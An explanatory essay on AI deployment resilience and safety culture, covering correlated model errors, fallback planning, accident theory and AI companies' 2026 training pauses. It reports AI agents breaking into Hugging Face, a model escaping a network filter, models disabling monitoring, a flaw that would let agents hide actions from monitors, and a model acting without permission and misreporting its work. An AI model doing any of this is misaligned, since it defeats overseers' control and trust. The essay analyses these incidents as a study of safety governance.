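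In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

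They also had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these exclusions were errors.

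In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate agreement on merit from shared bias. They asked ten open models from ten companies to choose between two invented applicants, and varied the name and graduation date on one CV to suggest a different race, sex or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, but the share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. It also made eight of the ten less favourable to older applicants. An audit of a single model could have found this bias, but not that almost all the other models shared it.

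Both hiring studies simulated the employers and used models well behind today's best. Real markets may also reduce some of the agreement. In a simulated freight market, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found extreme agreement among AI agents on the first day, but whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions.

### Why changing supplier may not give independence

A second supplier protects a customer from a contract dispute or a failure in the first supplier's systems, but gives less protection from model errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one set of 71 models, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on errors, while sharing a developer went with only 2.2 points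 more. In a larger set, the developer mattered more than accuracy. A customer who chooses the two most accurate models may therefore get two that fail on the same cases.

Suppliers may also have connections that customers can't see. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. Suppliers can depend on the same data centres too. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic may be paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. If so, one data centre failure might affect both SpaceX's own Grok models and the Claude models that a company keeps as a fallback.

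Using one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked as correct the wrong answers it would also have given. A company that tests its fallback this way could miss a fault that the fallback shares with the main model.

In the worst case, the same danger affects models across the industry. O'Brien and colleagues note that all models above a certain size, or of a certain design, might have the same dangerous capability. Governments might then want several developers to withdraw their models at once, and services would lose both their main model and its substitutes.

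### Preparing for a withdrawal

Customers can protect themselves from unannounced changes by pinning the version they use. They can then run a new version beside the old one and compare the two before switching (tianpan.co). But a pinned version also keeps its faults. If a hospital takes 30 days to validate each new version, it will run with a known fault for 30 days after the developer has repaired it. The developer can protect the hospital sooner by applying an outside filter to every version at once, though the filter may also block requests the hospital needs.

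Fixed versions last only until the developer retires them, and the recommended replacement may soon change. In mid-November 2026, TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol as a replacement for GPT-5. By the start of December, OpenAI recommended GPT-6.2 Sol, so a customer who had prepared early might have had to test again. Notice periods help with planned retirements like this one, but a developer cannot give six months' notice of a dangerous fault, and customers of Fable 5 had only hours.

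O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers write agreed fallbacks for emergencies into their contracts with safety-critical customers. Although a contract can settle who pays for an interruption, it cannot ensure that the fallback works. An older model with a shorter input limit, for example, will reject some prompts written for the newer one. The only way to find out whether a fallback works is to run real work on it from time to time.

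A fallback that works for one customer may fail when all of them need it at once. Suppose one supplier handles 60 million requests an hour, and another handles 30 million and has capacity for 40 million. If the first stops and all its customers switch to the second, demand will exceed capacity by 50 million requests an hour, and the overload may bring down the second supplier too. Reserving capacity would prevent this, but somebody has to pay for machines that are usually idle.

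Manual operation avoids both shared errors and reliance on shared capacity, but it is slow and staff lose practice. An insurer that processes 2,000 claims a day with a model but could process only 300 by hand needs to decide beforehand which 300 come first. It also needs to keep enough people who can do the work, which reduces the savings that led it to adopt the model.

Few companies will pay for idle capacity or spare staff unless a rule requires it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. It requires them to plan how they would leave technology suppliers that support critical functions, and to assess whether they depend too much on one of them. These rules help, but if every bank's plan names the same alternative supplier, the plans could all fail together even if each looks sound on its own, so supervisors have to compare them.

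Developers still have their own reasons to delay withdrawing a model, even when there are rules for customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool their losses, as shipowners do in mutual insurance clubs, so that a company that has to withdraw a model does not bear the whole cost. The club would need entry rules to keep out careless developers who expected others to pay.

For some uses, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to rely on a substitute when the model fails.

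## Can these measures replace safety culture, or do they depend on it?

Staged release, rollback and isolation make an organisation less dependent on people being alert when something fails. But people still have to decide beforehand what to monitor, how much evidence should stop a release, and who may overrule the result. Accident researchers disagree about whether better structures or better habits improve those decisions more.

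### One accident, several explanations

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, compares rival explanations of this and other accidents involving military software.

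The structural explanation, which follows Perrow, starts with complexity and speed. The decision to fire came only four minutes after the plane appeared on radar. By one account, Aegis automatically changed the plane's track number and gave the old number to a US aircraft landing on a carrier, so when the crew asked about the old number, they got data on the wrong plane. Someone who holds this view would change the system's design, and the incentives of whoever builds and runs it, before asking crews to take more care.

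High-reliability theory puts more weight on the crew. One officer responsible for the ship's weapons disliked computers and, according to a colleague, used his screen for sticky notes. The theory grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids that had avoided major accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits that such organisations share:

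- They study near misses, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They employ people with varied expertise, who will question the obvious interpretation.
- A small group always has a detailed picture of what the system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

Dietterich adds that the Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after the accident. For AI, he recommends using several different models, so that one model's error doesn't decide the outcome. He also thinks AI systems should watch their human colleagues for complacency and have the power to halt operations.

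Later evidence weakens both proposals. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions two cases that OpenAI disclosed in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. A model with the power to halt operations would itself need a lot of oversight.

Dietterich's advice on where not to use AI has held up better. When police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events, they caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms were wrong. An officer in a gunfight can't check an alarm from a body camera the way police at an event can. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. Perrow would have agreed, though he expected there to be more such places.

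The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, including Dulac, argue that Perrow gives up on engineering too soon and that high-reliability theorists confuse reliability with safety. A part can do what its designers specified and still contribute to an accident. Aegis, for instance, supplied correct altitudes in a form that a crew under stress could easily misread.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this systems approach to AI. They see design, incentives and culture as parts of a single system for controlling hazards, so they would not choose one over the others. They also argue that before a disaster somebody usually knew of the hazard and the organisation failed to act, which contradicts the idea that disasters come from interactions nobody could have foreseen. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem's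 record in a military tanker was evidence enough, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts, rewards for habitual sceptics, and records linking each requirement to someone responsible for it. They warn that audits and benchmarks can become rituals that reduce no risk. However, their evidence comes from disasters, where warnings are easy to find in hindsight, and organisations that never had an accident may have ignored just as many warnings.

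Ding's own explanation starts in the 1970s, when RCA was developing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of the system, wanted the display to show how fast a plane's altitude was changing. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper. By Jaffe's account, the Navy discussed the software specification with RCA in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. By the time crews could test the system, it was too late to change the basic design. The official report on the accident mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

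Ding found a similar history behind the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Training exercises had already shown that the batteries had trouble telling friend from foe. The cases are all American, and Ding acknowledges that each rival theory explains part of them.

If Ding is right, rollouts and rollbacks come too late to correct many of the decisions that matter. OpenAI overruled testers who thought GPT-4o seemed off, leaving them in much the same position as Jaffe. Ding also notes that many of the operations studied in high-reliability research protected safety from competing goals. AI companies have no such protection because they are racing each other for customers.

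### Where judgement remains

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this left out some other work in which models used tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. No automatic rule could have made up for this choice, because it can respond only to what somebody has decided to monitor.

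Deciding whether to stop also means weighing a known cost against a possible harm. Suppose pausing a training run costs a company $1 million, and an alert may mean that an agent has escaped and will do $100 million of damage. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real escape is above 1 per cent. But if the company expects to pay for only $10 million of the damage, pausing saves it money only when the chance is above 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, it would carry on, even though the expected damage is five times the cost of pausing.

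Making the company liable for all the damage would correct this, which supports the structural view. A culture in which staff count harm to strangers as their own would have the same effect. But even good incentives depend on people estimating the danger honestly. If the chance of damage is 5 per cent and a team under pressure to finish persuades itself that it is only 0.5 per cent, the team will carry on even under full liability.

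### Rules that stop work without a debate

A fixed rule commits a team before it knows how inconvenient stopping will be. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts requires staff to pause if in doubt, so anyone who wants to continue must justify it. The rule also takes a lot of computing power, because the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the work it checks.

An early test of the rule came on 20 September, when a model in training got past a network filter and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Detection worked far better than in July, but an automatic stop is useful only if someone has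 checked that it works.

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a gentler rule, the error budget. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability may be down for 43 minutes in 30 days. A team that uses up this allowance stops releasing new features until the service is back within its target. Developers who want to release and operators who want stability have less to argue about, because both accepted the target beforehand.

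By that standard, OpenAI's outage of December 2024 used up more than five months' allowance. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have used none, because the servers were answering normally. A company could set a budget for harmful answers too, but it would have to decide what counts as harmful and how many are tolerable. Even one answer giving working instructions for a biological weapon would be too many. Google's published example of a budget policy also exempts urgent security fixes and sends disputes to the chief technology officer, so some decisions still depend on judgement.

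AI companies have also written stopping rules for whole models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. Nine contain conditions for halting a planned release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All 12 provide for changes to the policy itself.

OpenAI's conditions for releasing a model are flexible. Its policy bars the release of a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company judges what is sufficient. Models at the more dangerous "Critical" level also need safeguards during development, but the policy doesn't rule out releasing them. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models OpenAI released in November had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

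At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people constrained by the safety rules can rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development, dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But the exception applies when rivals are close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI also began revising its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though it said that it wanted to broaden the rules.

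Outside authority can make that harder. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any material change within 30 days, so a company can't quietly loosen its rules, but it still chooses its own thresholds. Florida's attorney general wants to go further and has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

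Outside checkers need access to the companies' systems, and so far the companies decide how much to give. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', except on subjects such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research but, according to METR, redacted some of the findings that METR could share. Such access helps outsiders discover problems but doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

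### The decisions to stop in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million.

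Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements from that pause proved insufficient. After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October.

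In its August post on alignment and security, Anthropic describes pausing some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. It came six months after the company dropped its pledge, so a company may pause without a rule that requires it to.

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that in tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done.

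OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a safety culture at work. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, which customers would have liked. OpenAI withheld it on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, because of faults that no outage monitor would record. After the GPT-4o episode, the company had promised to block launches over behavioural problems, and it seems to have kept that promise.

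But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Florida was seeking its injunction, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Each training pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents had reached outside systems, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the July incident. Separating the effect of culture from that of pressure would require a case in which a company accepted a loss by stopping while nobody outside was watching, and no such case is public. Both may have contributed, since outside pressure gives more influence to employees who already want to stop.

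Later events are just as ambiguous. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, while it was raising money and days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. OpenAI may have fixed the faults quickly, or it may have rushed the release.

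The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, found several new weaknesses during their pilot, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

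OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raises more doubt about its culture. It fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Training resumed the same day, though nothing published connects the two events. OpenAI says that the researchers broke its policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. They deny leaking anything. They accuse the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

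OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, some of which would help attackers. But in high-reliability theory, safety depends on people reporting problems freely, and the dismissals could discourage that even if they were justified. Wang fears that employees will now be too afraid to be honest with auditors.

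### Does easy rollback encourage hasty releases?

OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", releasing increasingly capable systems one after another and learning from how people use each one. Developers cannot foresee every use or abuse in a laboratory, and society needs time to adapt. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company contrasted this approach with its earlier caution over GPT-2.

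Miles Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, replied that the company was rewriting history, because the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. He thought the company's new account set up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety culture had taken second place to products.

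Ding's research supports part of OpenAI's case. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, US Air Force engineers repaired overloaded planning software within 12 hours because they routinely worked closely with the people who relied on it. Those people were professional planners, but a public release also exposes people who never agreed to help with testing. Ding also doubts that this way of working suits systems with very high stakes, such as nuclear command and control.

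If easy rollback makes teams careless, the teams that recover fastest should also have more failed releases. The best-known data come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme that surveys people who build software. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2024* sorts teams into four groups.

| Group | How often it releases | Time to recover from a failed release | Share of releases that fail |
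|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Whenever it needs to | Under an hour | 5 per cent |
| High | Between once a day and once a week | Under a day | 20 per cent |
| Medium | Between once a week and once a month | Under a day | 10 per cent |
| Low | Between once a month and once every six months | A week to a month | 40 per cent |

The results for the elite and low groups contradict the claim, since the elite group recovers fastest and fails least, while the low group recovers slowest and fails most. The results for the two middle groups are less reassuring, because both recover within a day but the one that releases more often fails twice as often. This doesn't prove that rollback makes people careful or careless, because a team's skill may explain both its fast recovery and its low failure rate.

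DORA's earlier surveys also compared structure with culture. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed about 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations. They measured coupling by asking whether a team could test and release its software without depending on other teams, and culture by asking, for example, whether an organisation punished people who brought bad news.

Loose coupling and a good culture were both associated with better performance. In the 2017 data, loose coupling contributed more to a team's ability to release safely at any time than automated testing and deployment did. Good technical practices also predicted a better culture, perhaps because people speak up more readily when a mistake is easy to reverse. On this evidence, structure and culture support each other.

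In the same research, approval by a manager or committee outside the team slowed releases without reducing the share that failed. That is a reason to doubt the value of committees that approve routine changes, but it is little evidence about a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

These surveys have serious limits. Respondents rate their own teams, so someone who likes their job may give generous answers about culture, architecture and performance, creating a correlation among the three. People also choose whether to take part. DORA counts a release as failed if it needs a quick repair or a rollback, so a team that narrowly escaped a catastrophe could give the same answers as a team that was never in danger.
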